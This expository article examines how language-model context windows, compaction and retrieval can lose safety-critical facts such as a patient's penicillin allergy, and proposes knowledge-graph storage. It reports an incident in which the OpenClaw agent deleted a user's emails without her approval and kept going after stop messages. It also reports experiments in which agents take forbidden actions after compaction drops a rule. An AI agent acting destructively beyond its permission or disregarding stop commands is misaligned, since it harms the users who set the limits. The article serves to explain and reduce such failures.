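# Storing safety-critical facts outside a language model's context window in a knowledge graph

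## Context windows, safety-critical facts and knowledge graphs

A large language model writes each reply from a limited amount of text, called its context window. In a long conversation, that text may no longer include something the user mentioned early on. If the missing item is a drug allergy or an instruction not to delete files, the reply can do harm. One proposed remedy is to store such items in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts outside the context window, and look them up when they are relevant to an action.

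*Relational Memory in LLMs*, Garner's article on the developer site DEV Community, illustrates the problem with a story. A new patient, John Doe, mentions at a physical that he is severely allergic to penicillin. His doctor works with a language model, so the allergy enters the model's context window with the rest of the visit notes. Over two days, the doctor uses the same model for research, other patients' intake and daily chores, adding thousands of words of unrelated text. Doe then returns with a sore throat and tests positive for strep, and the doctor asks the model for the standard first-line antibiotic, which is penicillin. By then the allergy has dropped out of the context window, and only the latest request about Doe remains.

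Garner's case is hypothetical, and its ending is a prediction. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*. They wrote 100 conversations in which a user mentions facts such as an allergy in passing. A small model recalled these facts 97% of the time with its full memory and 0–1% of the time after most compression methods. The failures were milder than the one Garner predicts. In 196 of 198, the model asked the user to supply the fact again, and it never named a different drug. Garner's doctor might therefore get a question instead of a prescription, but it would be unwise to rely on that, because a request for "the standard" drug does little to prompt a question.

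### What a model receives in each call

Models process text as tokens, which can be single characters, whole words or pieces of long words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 Gemini tokens at about 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can process in one call. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, this limit covers the developer's instructions, every message, documents, images, tool descriptions, tool results and the model's own output, including any reasoning it writes before the answer.

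The model keeps nothing between calls. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* instructs developers to send the full history every time. A chat that looks continuous to the user is a series of separate calls. When the doctor types a tenth message, the software sends it along with the first nine and their replies. Both companies can also store the transcript on their servers so that the developer sends only what is new. The model still depends on the full transcript, and OpenAI bills every earlier token in the conversation as input.

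The harness is the software that builds each prompt, runs the tools the model calls for and manages the history. In Google's *Manage application history*, the application stores the messages and selects the relevant ones for each call. So when an allergy disappears from a prompt, the cause is often a rule that a programmer wrote into the harness, and a more capable model would not have prevented the omission.

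How long a fact stays in the context window depends partly on where it sits. A system message carries the developer's standing instructions, and the harness normally sends it whole with every call. User turns hold what the person typed, and they move further back as the conversation grows. Tool outputs hold what a program returned, such as Doe's record from the clinic's database. They can be short-lived, because Anthropic offers developers a setting that clears old tool results during long tasks. An allergy that the model looked up at nine o'clock may be missing by eleven, even though the surrounding chat is still there.

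Stored memory is kept outside the conversation. Red Hat's *From context to dreams* (2026) defines it as "persistent, queryable storage" from which a system can recall past interactions, accumulated knowledge and preferences. A stored fact can affect a reply only after the harness copies it into the prompt.

### How large windows are, and what happens when they fill

Garner's two days of clinic work would fill only a small part of the largest current windows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input. Google gives Gemini 4 a window of 1,048,576 tokens for input, reasoning and output together, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for each of the four models in its autumn 2026 line-up. By Google's ratio, a million tokens is between 600,000 and 800,000 English words.

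But these figures are for developers who call the model directly, and products built on the same models often allow much less. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026), a third-party guide, reports that in September 2026 ChatGPT's instant models had 27,000 tokens on the free plan, 54,000 on Plus and 128,000 on Pro. An OpenAI help page for the older GPT-5.5 Instant put the free plan at 16,000. A busy clinic could fill any of the smaller windows. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists Claude Opus 4.6 with 500,000 tokens in the chat product, up to a million in the coding tool Claude Code and 200,000 in Claude Cowork. Whether an allergy will still be in the window therefore depends on the product as well as the model.

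Memory also limits the context window when a model runs on a phone or laptop. The model keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for every token it has processed. Zhu and colleagues put the cache at 56 kilobytes per token for the small model they tested. About a month of conversation, or 100,000 tokens, would need 5.7 gigabytes, while a compressed copy of the model itself needs 3.8 gigabytes.

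Video also takes up space in a context window. In one of Google's examples, a one-hour video lecture comes to about 1.08 million tokens with default processing, more than Gemini 4 can take.

*Application-Layer Dual Memory for Conversational AI* (Jena, Padmanabhan and Arumugam, 2026) points out that every new conversation starts from zero, regardless of the size of the context window. If the doctor opens a new chat for Doe's second visit, the allergy is missing from the start. This version of Garner's story works better than his own because the context window doesn't have to overflow for the allergy to be lost.

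Context overflow occurs when a conversation no longer fits in the context window, so text must be cut or compressed, or the input refused. Garner describes cutting the oldest text first, and Anthropic confirms that chat interfaces can work on this "first in, first out" basis. Anthropic's developer interface instead returns an error when the input alone is too long. The error has a safety advantage because somebody notices the overflow.

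The usual form of compression is compaction, which replaces older conversation with a shorter version, typically a summary written by a model. This preserves the thread of the conversation but may lose details. Compaction can also start well before the window is full. OpenAI lets developers set the token count that triggers it, and its sample code uses 200,000. OpenAI returns the compacted item encrypted and describes it as "not intended to be human-interpretable", so nobody at the clinic could open it to check whether the allergy was still there.

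### Stores and how software searches them

Most systems that store conversation outside the context window search it by meaning. They convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Similarity retrieval embeds the user's new message and fetches the stored texts with the closest embeddings.

The harness that Jena and colleagues built splits each message into verbatim chunks of at most 1,000 characters and stores each chunk with an embedding of 384 numbers. On every turn, it scores each chunk's similarity to the new message, discards those scoring below 0.4, and places up to five of the rest in the prompt. As the context window fills, it inserts fewer and shorter chunks, and shortly before compaction it inserts none.

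A note's closeness in meaning to a request is an imperfect guide to its usefulness. In an example from *MemGuard* (2026), a user asks for their own blood type. The search returns two notes, that the user exercises regularly and that they had a check-up last year, and the model answers "O+". Both notes are accurate and related to health, but neither gives a blood type. In Doe's case, a search might instead rank the useful remark too low to fetch, because the remark is about an allergy and the doctor's request is about strep and antibiotics.

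A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by labelled relations. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (John Doe, HAS_ALLERGY_TO, penicillin). The relation's label is called the edge type. A program can request every HAS_ALLERGY_TO relation that starts at John Doe and get an exact answer without using similarity scores. Garner proposes running that lookup whenever a request concerns medication and putting the result at the front of the prompt.

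The lookup is exact, but a person or program must first turn speech into triples. In Garner's example, Doe said only that he was severely allergic, but the graph records the severity as anaphylaxis, a life-threatening reaction.

### Facts and constraints

A safety-critical fact is one whose omission can make an answer or action harmful. Doe's allergy, for example, matters when someone is choosing a drug for him but not when someone is moving his appointment. A harness can reasonably keep the allergy in a store and fetch it when medication comes up, but this works only if the harness detects that medication has come up.

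A constraint is a standing instruction that limits how a task may be done. Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, to sort out an overfull mailbox and adds, "Do not delete anything until I confirm." This instruction applies to every step the agent takes, whatever the topic, including steps that don't mention deletion, such as "archive the newsletters" or "free up some space". A search triggered by topic could easily miss it when it matters. The obvious solution is to pin the constraint, which means exempting it from compaction and inserting it in every later prompt.

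Constraints are also more likely to change than allergies. Doe's allergy will probably still apply next year, but the ban on deletion ends once the user confirms. A harness that kept inserting the ban after that would be giving the model a false instruction.

The distinction between facts about a patient and rules can blur. In one of the remarks that Zhu and colleagues planted in their conversations, a user says their dietitian told them to avoid a certain food completely because of their condition. This is a fact about a patient in the form of a rule. A system could store it as either, but the choice should depend on whether the information needs to be in the prompt always or only when food comes up.

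### Three failures that people call forgetting

When a model overlooks something a user told it, people tend to say that it forgot. The word covers at least three different faults.

Sometimes the harness cuts the message that mentions the allergy, or a summary leaves the allergy out, and the system can't reach any other copy. Zhu and colleagues measured losses of this kind, although the software in their tests discarded parts of the key-value cache and left the written transcript unchanged.

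In other cases the text is in the prompt but has too little influence on the answer. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect called context rot. *Medication counseling with large language models* (2026) notes that models are especially likely to ignore relevant facts in the middle of the window, and that such lapses in advice about medicines can harm people's health. A larger window does not fix this problem and may make it worse.

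The text can also be kept in a store but never reach the prompt. Anthropic's chat product, for instance, keeps the full history of a conversation after summarising the earlier part. Doe's exact words would still exist, but they could affect the prescription only if something brought them back into the context window.

To tell these faults apart, a developer can save the exact prompt that the harness sent and look for the allergy in it. Retention means that the allergy is in the prompt. If it is missing, the next place to look is the store. Compliance means that the answer respects the allergy, and it needs a separate check because a model can receive the allergy in its prompt and still recommend penicillin.

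*MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory systems for personalised healthcare, classified the errors of three such systems. In about 40% of cases, the system failed to retrieve the key facts. In about 18%, the answer ignored facts specific to the patient, and in about 12%, the system retrieved the right evidence but the model reasoned wrongly from it. Storing facts outside the window therefore still leaves plenty of room for error, both in retrieving them and in how the model uses them.

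The 40% probably includes both stored facts that the search missed and facts that nobody saved, because the search comes back empty in either case. *MedGraph* (2026) compared wrong answers with the contents of each system's memory and found facts that were never stored, stored incompletely, stored in a form that was hard to find, or stored without saying whom they were about. A note that reads "allergic to penicillin" is of little use to a doctor if it might refer to the patient's daughter.

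## When a fact is still in the window but is given too little weight

A fact can be in the prompt and still have little effect on the answer, because a model does not use every token equally. Before it produces a new token, it computes a score for each earlier one, which is high when that token matches what the model is working on. A calculation called attention then turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, gives a formula for the share that goes to a fact. In simpler notation, it is

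$$\text{share} = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + \dots + e^{r_n}}$$

Here $f$ is the fact's score, and $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the scores of the other tokens in the prompt.

As an invented example, suppose John Doe's allergy scores 10 and each of 1,000 unrelated tokens scores 0. The allergy then gets 96% of the attention. Adding one more token that scores 10 cuts its share to 49%, about the same effect as adding 22,000 unrelated tokens. Length matters more if the fact is a weaker match. At a score of 7, the allergy gets 52% of the attention among 1,000 unrelated tokens but only 3% among 32,000. Real models repeat this calculation many times in many layers, so no single share decides the answer.

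### Competing text and distance

Liu tested how competing information affects recall in five small open models. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. When random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence filled the rest of the prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the filler was other sentences about secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

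Most of the damage came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models scored 97–100% without such a contradiction and 25–52% with at least one. Codes for other things did little harm, although Liu could not measure their effect separately in longer prompts. So in Garner's clinic, an old form saying Doe has no known allergies may matter more than other patients' allergies.

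The fact's share of attention also explained 35–58% of the variation in how far the model's confidence in the right code fell, while length explained 2–8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, confidence fell little until the share dropped to about 35%, then fell steeply. Liu measured attention without changing it, so the result is a correlation.

It is less clear whether distance alone does harm. In an earlier experiment, Du and colleagues hid the filler from the model but kept the fact just as far from the question. Accuracy still fell, and they concluded that length alone hurts performance. Liu repeated the experiment and saw a similar fall on multiple-choice questions. In the secret-code task, however, accuracy fell by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens when the filler was hidden, but did not fall when the same filler was visible. Liu suggests that long hidden gaps disrupt the model because they never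 occur in training. But visible blank space also cut accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, from 59% to 36% at 4,096 tokens. Length may therefore matter more for reasoning than for looking up a fact.

### Position in the prompt

The best-known early result on position comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2024), by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They gave models a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. Models did best when it came first or last. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle.

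Current models show much less of this. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 20 documents per prompt, 500 questions in each of four languages and five positions for the right document. The gap between the best and worst positions in English was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Most models still did slightly worse when the right document was in the middle. Models that write out their reasoning before answering performed more evenly across positions. Twenty documents take up only a small part of a million-token window, so the test is weak evidence about how models treat a fact buried under days of conversation.

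For *Context Rot* (2025), Chroma, a company that sells search software for AI applications, tested 18 models by placing one sentence at 11 positions in prompts of eight lengths. The sentence's position made no notable difference, but accuracy fell as the prompts grew longer. It fell faster when the question and the sentence were less similar in meaning. Even one distractor, a sentence on the same topic that did not answer the question, lowered accuracy.

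Chroma attributed the decline to length because it kept the question and the target sentence fixed. Liu objects that a longer prompt also contains more text that can compete with the target sentence. Chroma wrote its target sentences to blend in with the surrounding essays, so its results can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of competing text. The finding about similarity is more worrying for Doe, because the same mismatch in topic that could make a search of stored notes miss his allergy could also make the model give it too little weight when it is in the prompt.

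### What current models can recall

A harder test, MRCR, fills a long conversation with similar requests and asks the model to reproduce its reply to a particular one, such as the third. *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) reported very different scores for models that all advertised million-token windows. On the MRCR version with eight similar requests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5% at a million tokens, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% between 512,000 and a million.

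The best scores have since risen sharply. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3% between 512,000 and a million, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. So not all current models lose track of material in long prompts.

Many models in use are weaker than that. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents and found a median loss of 10.4 points as the prompt grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, though one model showed no decline. Most models also invented more answers about things the documents did not mention. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 42% to 54%.

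### Rules that fade during a conversation

Models do worse when a constraint has to affect replies without anyone mentioning it than when a recall test asks for a fact directly. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials with 12 models in a scripted software-debugging session. In the second turn, the model opened a policy file with three requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the script prompted the model for a long report on the incident, and a program checked the report against every rule.

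Mistral Large 3 gave the incident number every time. It obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials after 5 turns, but in only 33% after 16 turns and 20% after 25. Gamage concludes that models keep following requirements as a conversation goes on but increasingly break prohibitions, and warns that a company could see the incident number in every reply and not notice the violations.

Gamage's rule-by-rule results, available for four models, are less tidy than that conclusion:

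- Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%. Its bans on the first person and on the word "however" still held in at least 97% of trials at turn 25.
- Qwen 3.5 always gave the incident number but often left out a required closing tag. It included the tag in 47% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 25.
- Gemma 4 31B obeyed nearly every rule at every depth, for reasons that Gamage could not establish.

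One of the other models, GPT-4o, broke at least one rule in almost every trial from turn 5 onwards, so a long conversation was not the cause.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern when three models had to follow a formatting instruction while doing another task. Bans on commas and certain words were among the instructions least affected. Compliance fell most, by up to 50 points, for instructions about how to end the reply, which may also explain Qwen's missing tag. Whether a rule is a ban therefore seems to matter less than which habit it works against and when in the reply it applies.

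A model's own replies may also explain part of Gamage's result. Each reply that contains the incident number gives the model another example to copy, while a reply without bullet points gives it a less visible example. Once the model uses bullet points, that reply becomes an example too. Gamage prefers the explanation that the growing conversation draws attention away from the policy file. The experiment could not separate the two causes, and the companies' interfaces don't show how much attention the model gives to each part of its context.

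Some evidence supports Gamage's explanation. The number of tokens, but not the number of turns, predicted failures. Gamage also added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all, to some trials. For comparison, two of the models received neutral descriptions of similar length, which accounted for 38% of the damage in one model and none in the other. As in Liu's experiment, the content of the extra text mattered more than its length.

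All eight of Gamage's rules concerned formatting, so the experiment did not test whether a rule like "never reveal a password" would fade at the same rate. However, a mailbox agent told not to delete anything is in a similar position to the models in the experiment, because deleting messages is a natural way to finish its task. The longest trials reached only about 35,000 tokens, far below current window limits, so a larger window would not have prevented the failures.

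Gamage recommends restating the rules before compliance drops below half, which for Mistral means about every 10 turns. A rule that protects people or data should be restated much sooner. In the trials with extra tool descriptions, Mistral was already breaking the ban on bullet points half the time at turn 5.

### Unstable refusals

Long prompts can also change whether a model refuses a harmful request. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful and harmless tasks that required simulated tools, and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens of other text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout.

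As GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose, its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so the rise does not mean that it became safer. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Grok's score on harmless tasks dropped to zero at 200,000 tokens, a tenth of its advertised window. Some refusals came only after the model had started using the tools, when part of the harm might already have happened.

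Performance fell faster for both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok when the added text came after the task, separating the task from the point where the model had to act. In Garner's story, two days of other work similarly separate Doe's allergy from the prescription.

The experiment is evidence that long prompts can disturb safe behaviour, but it tested refusals, which models learn in training. It did not measure how often a model overlooks a patient's allergy stated in the prompt. The models are also from 2025, and much of the added text was random tokens, which a clinic would not produce.

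### Being asked for a fact and having to apply it

In *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 recalled up to 7,000 structured facts from a single prompt without an error. That result is compatible with the failures above because the tasks differ. Zahn and Chana's questions named the drug, the target and the type of test, which together identified exactly one fact. Under the attention formula, such a question probably gives that fact a very high score.

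The question "What is John Doe allergic to?" has a direct answer in the context window. To use the same fact when answering "What is the first-line antibiotic for strep?", the model must first work out that allergies are relevant and then look for one. It must also overcome a strong tendency to give the usual answer, penicillin. Reasoning before answering may help the model consider allergies, although Li and colleagues tested questions with direct answers, not this unprompted use of a fact.

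Several experiments have measured separately whether a model recalls a fact and whether it uses that fact. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models developed ideas over several turns under a fixed set of requirements. When asked at the end, they restated the requirements with 97.3% accuracy, yet some of their proposals violated those requirements. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) examined 100 failures of a system that plays a character over long dialogues. In 64 of them, the model had received the relevant memory but its reply did not reflect it. The researchers had chosen cases that tested the use of memories, so 64% is not a general failure rate.

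Recent models make such mistakes too. In an example from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product priced above $50. Eight turns later, with that instruction still in the conversation, it recommended headphones and gave their price as $349.

The gap can also appear without a long conversation. In *SAFEHARNESS*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) told a model controlling a robot arm not to touch an obstacle. The model identified the obstacle and restated the instruction, but in most trials the arm still hit the obstacle. They attribute this mainly to poor path planning, which more attention to the instruction might not correct. A developer who wants to know whether a model will prescribe safely therefore has to test its prescriptions, because a high recall score only shows that the model can find a fact when asked.

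### What a larger window fixes

The case for larger windows is strongest when the facts don't fit in the current one. In Zahn and Chana's test, the request failed at 8,000 facts because they took up about 216,000 tokens and the window held 200,000. A million-token window would hold them all. It would also postpone compaction, and a model that recalls as well as GPT-6 Astra could still answer questions about something said hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier.

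A larger context window does not ensure that the model uses everything in it. *TokenMizer* (Mishra, 2026) cites Paulsen's estimate that models with an advertised window of 128,000 tokens may handle complex coding tasks reliably only up to 16,000. The reliable length depends on the model and the task, and GPT-6 Astra's scores suggest that it has risen for plain recall. Gamage's results are a reason not to assume that it has also risen for rules.

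Longer prompts also cost more to process, because each new token draws on all the earlier ones. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) measured three large open models and found that generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. Customers may not notice, because providers usually charge a fixed price per token.

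Belcak and colleagues argue that most work doesn't need long context windows. With frequent compaction, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost little or no accuracy on a broad set of tasks. This is good evidence about ordinary work, but an average score may barely change if compaction drops an allergy that matters in one task out of thousands.

A larger window also doesn't carry anything over into a new chat. OpenAI has added storage outside the window even for GPT-6 Astra. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the model can keep notes when the window fills and search the text of earlier windows.

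### Window size and model size

A model's size, meaning its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), does not determine how much text it accepts. Belcak and colleagues list a window of 256,000 tokens for Qwen 3.6, which has 27 billion parameters, and 200,000 for MiniMax M2.7, which has 230 billion. Hadeliya and colleagues list a million tokens for GPT-4.1-nano, a small model as its name suggests, and 400,000 for GPT-5.

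A longer window requires more memory while the model runs, and the model needs training to handle long text. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that training on longer stretches of text at first made models better at predicting the next token but eventually made them worse, with the best results generally at intermediate lengths.

Li and colleagues found that larger models were generally less sensitive to where information appeared in the window. But Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models in the comparison on document questions, scored 26.5 points lower when the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and it fell behind several much smaller models.

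## When summarising or trimming a conversation deletes the fact

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails without her approval. Yue wrote in posts that Willison (2026) reproduced that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

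Yue had used the agent this way on a small test inbox without trouble. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that the instruction was only in the chat. OpenClaw also has a memory file that survives compaction, but the agent added Yue's rule to it only after the deletions. The test inbox could not have exposed the fault because a short conversation never needs compacting.

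Accounts of the damage differ. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted "a huge chunk" of the emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt. Yue diagnosed the cause herself, and none of these accounts includes the summary that replaced her chat, which would be needed to confirm her diagnosis.

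Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop. The screenshot that Willison describes shows three such messages between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, the last in capitals. These messages were new, so the earlier compaction could not have removed them. Either the harness didn't pass them to the model in time or the model continued regardless. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that a plain "stop" would have worked, because OpenClaw's code treats that word as a command.

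### How compaction replaces a conversation

Compaction starts when a conversation reaches a set share of the context window. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the condition as

$$\ell(H) \geq \alpha L_{\max}$$

Here $\ell(H)$ is the conversation's length in tokens, $L_{\max}$ is the context window's size and $\alpha$ is the chosen share of that window. With a 128,000-token window and a share of 80%, compaction starts at about 102,000 tokens. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual share at 90–95%. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, cites reports of some developers starting compaction much earlier, at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. Tool results count towards the total, so an agent that reads emails can trigger compaction after only a few messages from its user.

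The harness then sends the conversation to a model, usually the one doing the task, with a prompt to summarise it. In its standard prompt, Anthropic asks for anything that would help the model continue, including the current state and next steps, but does not mention constraints. OpenClaw uses a prompt called Pi, which has fixed headings such as "Goal", "Progress", "Next Steps" and "Constraints & Preferences". The model may write "(none)" under the last of these. If Yue's diagnosis is right, her instruction disappeared even though the summary had a heading for it.

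Next, the harness discards the old conversation and continues from the summary. In Wang and colleagues' tests, conversations of about 100,000 tokens shrank to summaries of between 350 and 860. Summary length hardly depended on conversation length. With one model and prompt, the summary grew only from 672 tokens to 857 as the conversation grew from 10,000 tokens to 100,000, so each summary token replaced about 15 tokens of the shorter conversation and 117 of the longer one.

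During a long task, the model summarises many times, writing each new summary from the previous one plus whatever has happened since. If one summary omits a constraint, later summaries can't recover it unless the user repeats it or the model comes across it again, for example in a file. Zahn and Chana saw losses build up in the same way when they repeatedly compacted a set of facts.

### An experiment modelled on the inbox incident

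Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could cause the failure Yue described. They built a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens in total, mostly from an archive of the energy company Enron. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and could list, read and delete messages. Its instructions were to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the conversation once, at 100,000 tokens, using OpenClaw's summary prompt. A script then told the agent to keep going, but never authorised a deletion.

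In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30 of them. In one of those 30, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten emails.

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost it (37%) and in two of the 25 that kept it (8%). Wang and colleagues produced only 20 summaries and continued each one with five different prompts, so only five distinct summaries kept the instruction. The experiment is good evidence that compaction can cause this failure, but with so few summaries it gives only a rough idea of how often.

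In 47 of the sessions that lost the instruction, the agent still deleted nothing. Its task was to suggest deletions, so even without the instruction to wait for permission, it could do harm only by going beyond that task. Keeping the instruction did not guarantee compliance. The agent disobeyed it in two of the sessions that kept it, and still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction.

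### How often summaries keep a constraint

For a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints, such as never opening files in a confidential folder or always using metric units. They inserted each constraint into 50 agent sessions with tools, 50 research tasks and 50 ordinary chats. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the constraint was still present after compaction, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with all of them.

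The following table gives the percentage of constraints kept when the user stated them in the first message. The unweighted average across the table is 17%.

| Compaction method | Agent sessions | Research tasks | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
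| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Keeping only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less useful words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.4-mini kept about half of the constraints on average, and the open models that wrote summaries kept 9%. The last two methods lower the overall average. One of them keeps only the last five turns, so it can't keep a constraint from the first. GPT-5.4-mini's task was also harder, because its conversations were about 220,000 tokens long, more than twice the length of the others.

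The chats did worst, probably in part because of how Wang and colleagues built them. Each was about 128 separate conversations joined together, so a summariser might have treated a rule from the first one as no longer applying, even though the rule began with "For the rest of this session". A single coherent chat might do better. But Garner's doctor, who used one conversation for research, several patients and daily chores, would have produced a chat much like these.

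Compaction lost more when conversations were longer. In the agent sessions, retention reached about 90% when the conversation was 10,000 tokens long, well above any open model's result at 100,000. If the harness waits until the context window is nearly full, a larger window delays compaction but is likely to increase how much of what the user said is lost each time. Starting earlier means compacting more often, and Wang and colleagues did not measure which schedule loses less over a whole session.

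Retention also depended on where a constraint appeared in the conversation. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, the summary of an agent session kept 36% of constraints from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each constraint was from the request for a summary, which comes at the end. Halving the conversation supported this explanation, as it raised retention for the first message to 59% but barely changed it for the last, at 81%. In *Lost in the Middle*, by contrast, models did well with information at the start. The low retention of early constraints is a problem for users because they tend to set out their rules before the work begins.

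Emphasising the constraint helped somewhat. With gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's prompt, retention rose from 9% to 22% when the constraint began with "This is an important constraint". Adding that it applied for the rest of the session raised this only to 24%. Repeating the constraint also helped, mostly over the first ten mentions, and the benefit levelled off by about 30. Wang and colleagues also told the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint, but retention in the chats stayed below 40%.

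Inserted rules might be easier to lose than rules that belong to the task, so Wang and colleagues collected 126 constraints that people had written in requests for software changes, along with records of agents doing the work. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, far more than in the other tests, because some agents had repeated a constraint while working.

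How much compaction changes behaviour depends on how well the model followed the constraint beforehand. Wang and colleagues tested this with six constraints in agent sessions where gpt-oss-120b could write replies and call tools freely. It complied in 73% of cases with the full conversation and 32% after compaction, barely above the 28% it reached without receiving the constraint. In a multiple-choice test with all 15 constraints, it chose the right option only 65% of the time even with the full conversation, against 46% without the constraint. A rule at the start of 100,000 tokens had already lost much of its influence before any summary removed it, as Gamage's results would suggest.

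### Whether the missing rule causes the violation

Chen tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Each session began with a rule, continued with ordinary work and ended with a request to do something the rule forbade. A program checked whether the model's final action had the forbidden effect, so the main result did not depend on another model's judgement.

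No model broke the rule when the rule and the full conversation were in context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of sessions. Each of these two figures comes from 189 sessions, out of 1,323 that Chen ran across seven conditions. When Chen left the rule out from the start, the models did what it would have forbidden in 47% of sessions, so the rate after compaction was nearly two-thirds of the rate without the rule.

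After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 each broke the rule in 59% of sessions, GPT-5.4-mini in 41%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4% and GLM-5.1 in none. DeepSeek broke the rule more often after compaction (16 of 27 sessions) than when it had never received the rule (10). Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending task look routine while leaving out the rule against it, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

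To connect the violations with the summaries, Chen had another model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. The models broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it, and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Repeating part of the analysis with three other judges gave almost the same result. These totals include sessions from a test in which Chen found that hostile text in a conversation can make its summary more likely to omit a rule.

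Sessions that lost the rule might also have differed from the others in other ways, so Chen edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of sessions when it was removed from the summary, and in none when it was put back into the same summary. This is the clearest evidence that deleting the rule causes violations.

Chen also wanted to rule out conversation length as a cause. GLM-5.1 never broke a visible rule in a full conversation of 5,900 tokens, so length wasn't responsible there. But in the much longer conversations that Wang and colleagues used, models neglected rules that were still present. In real work, deletion and neglect can occur in the same session.

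### The summariser and the agent

One model can write the summary and another can act on it. To separate the two roles, Chen had each of three models act on its own summaries and on those of the other two. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which the acting model broke the rule, with 15 sessions for each pairing.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
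| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

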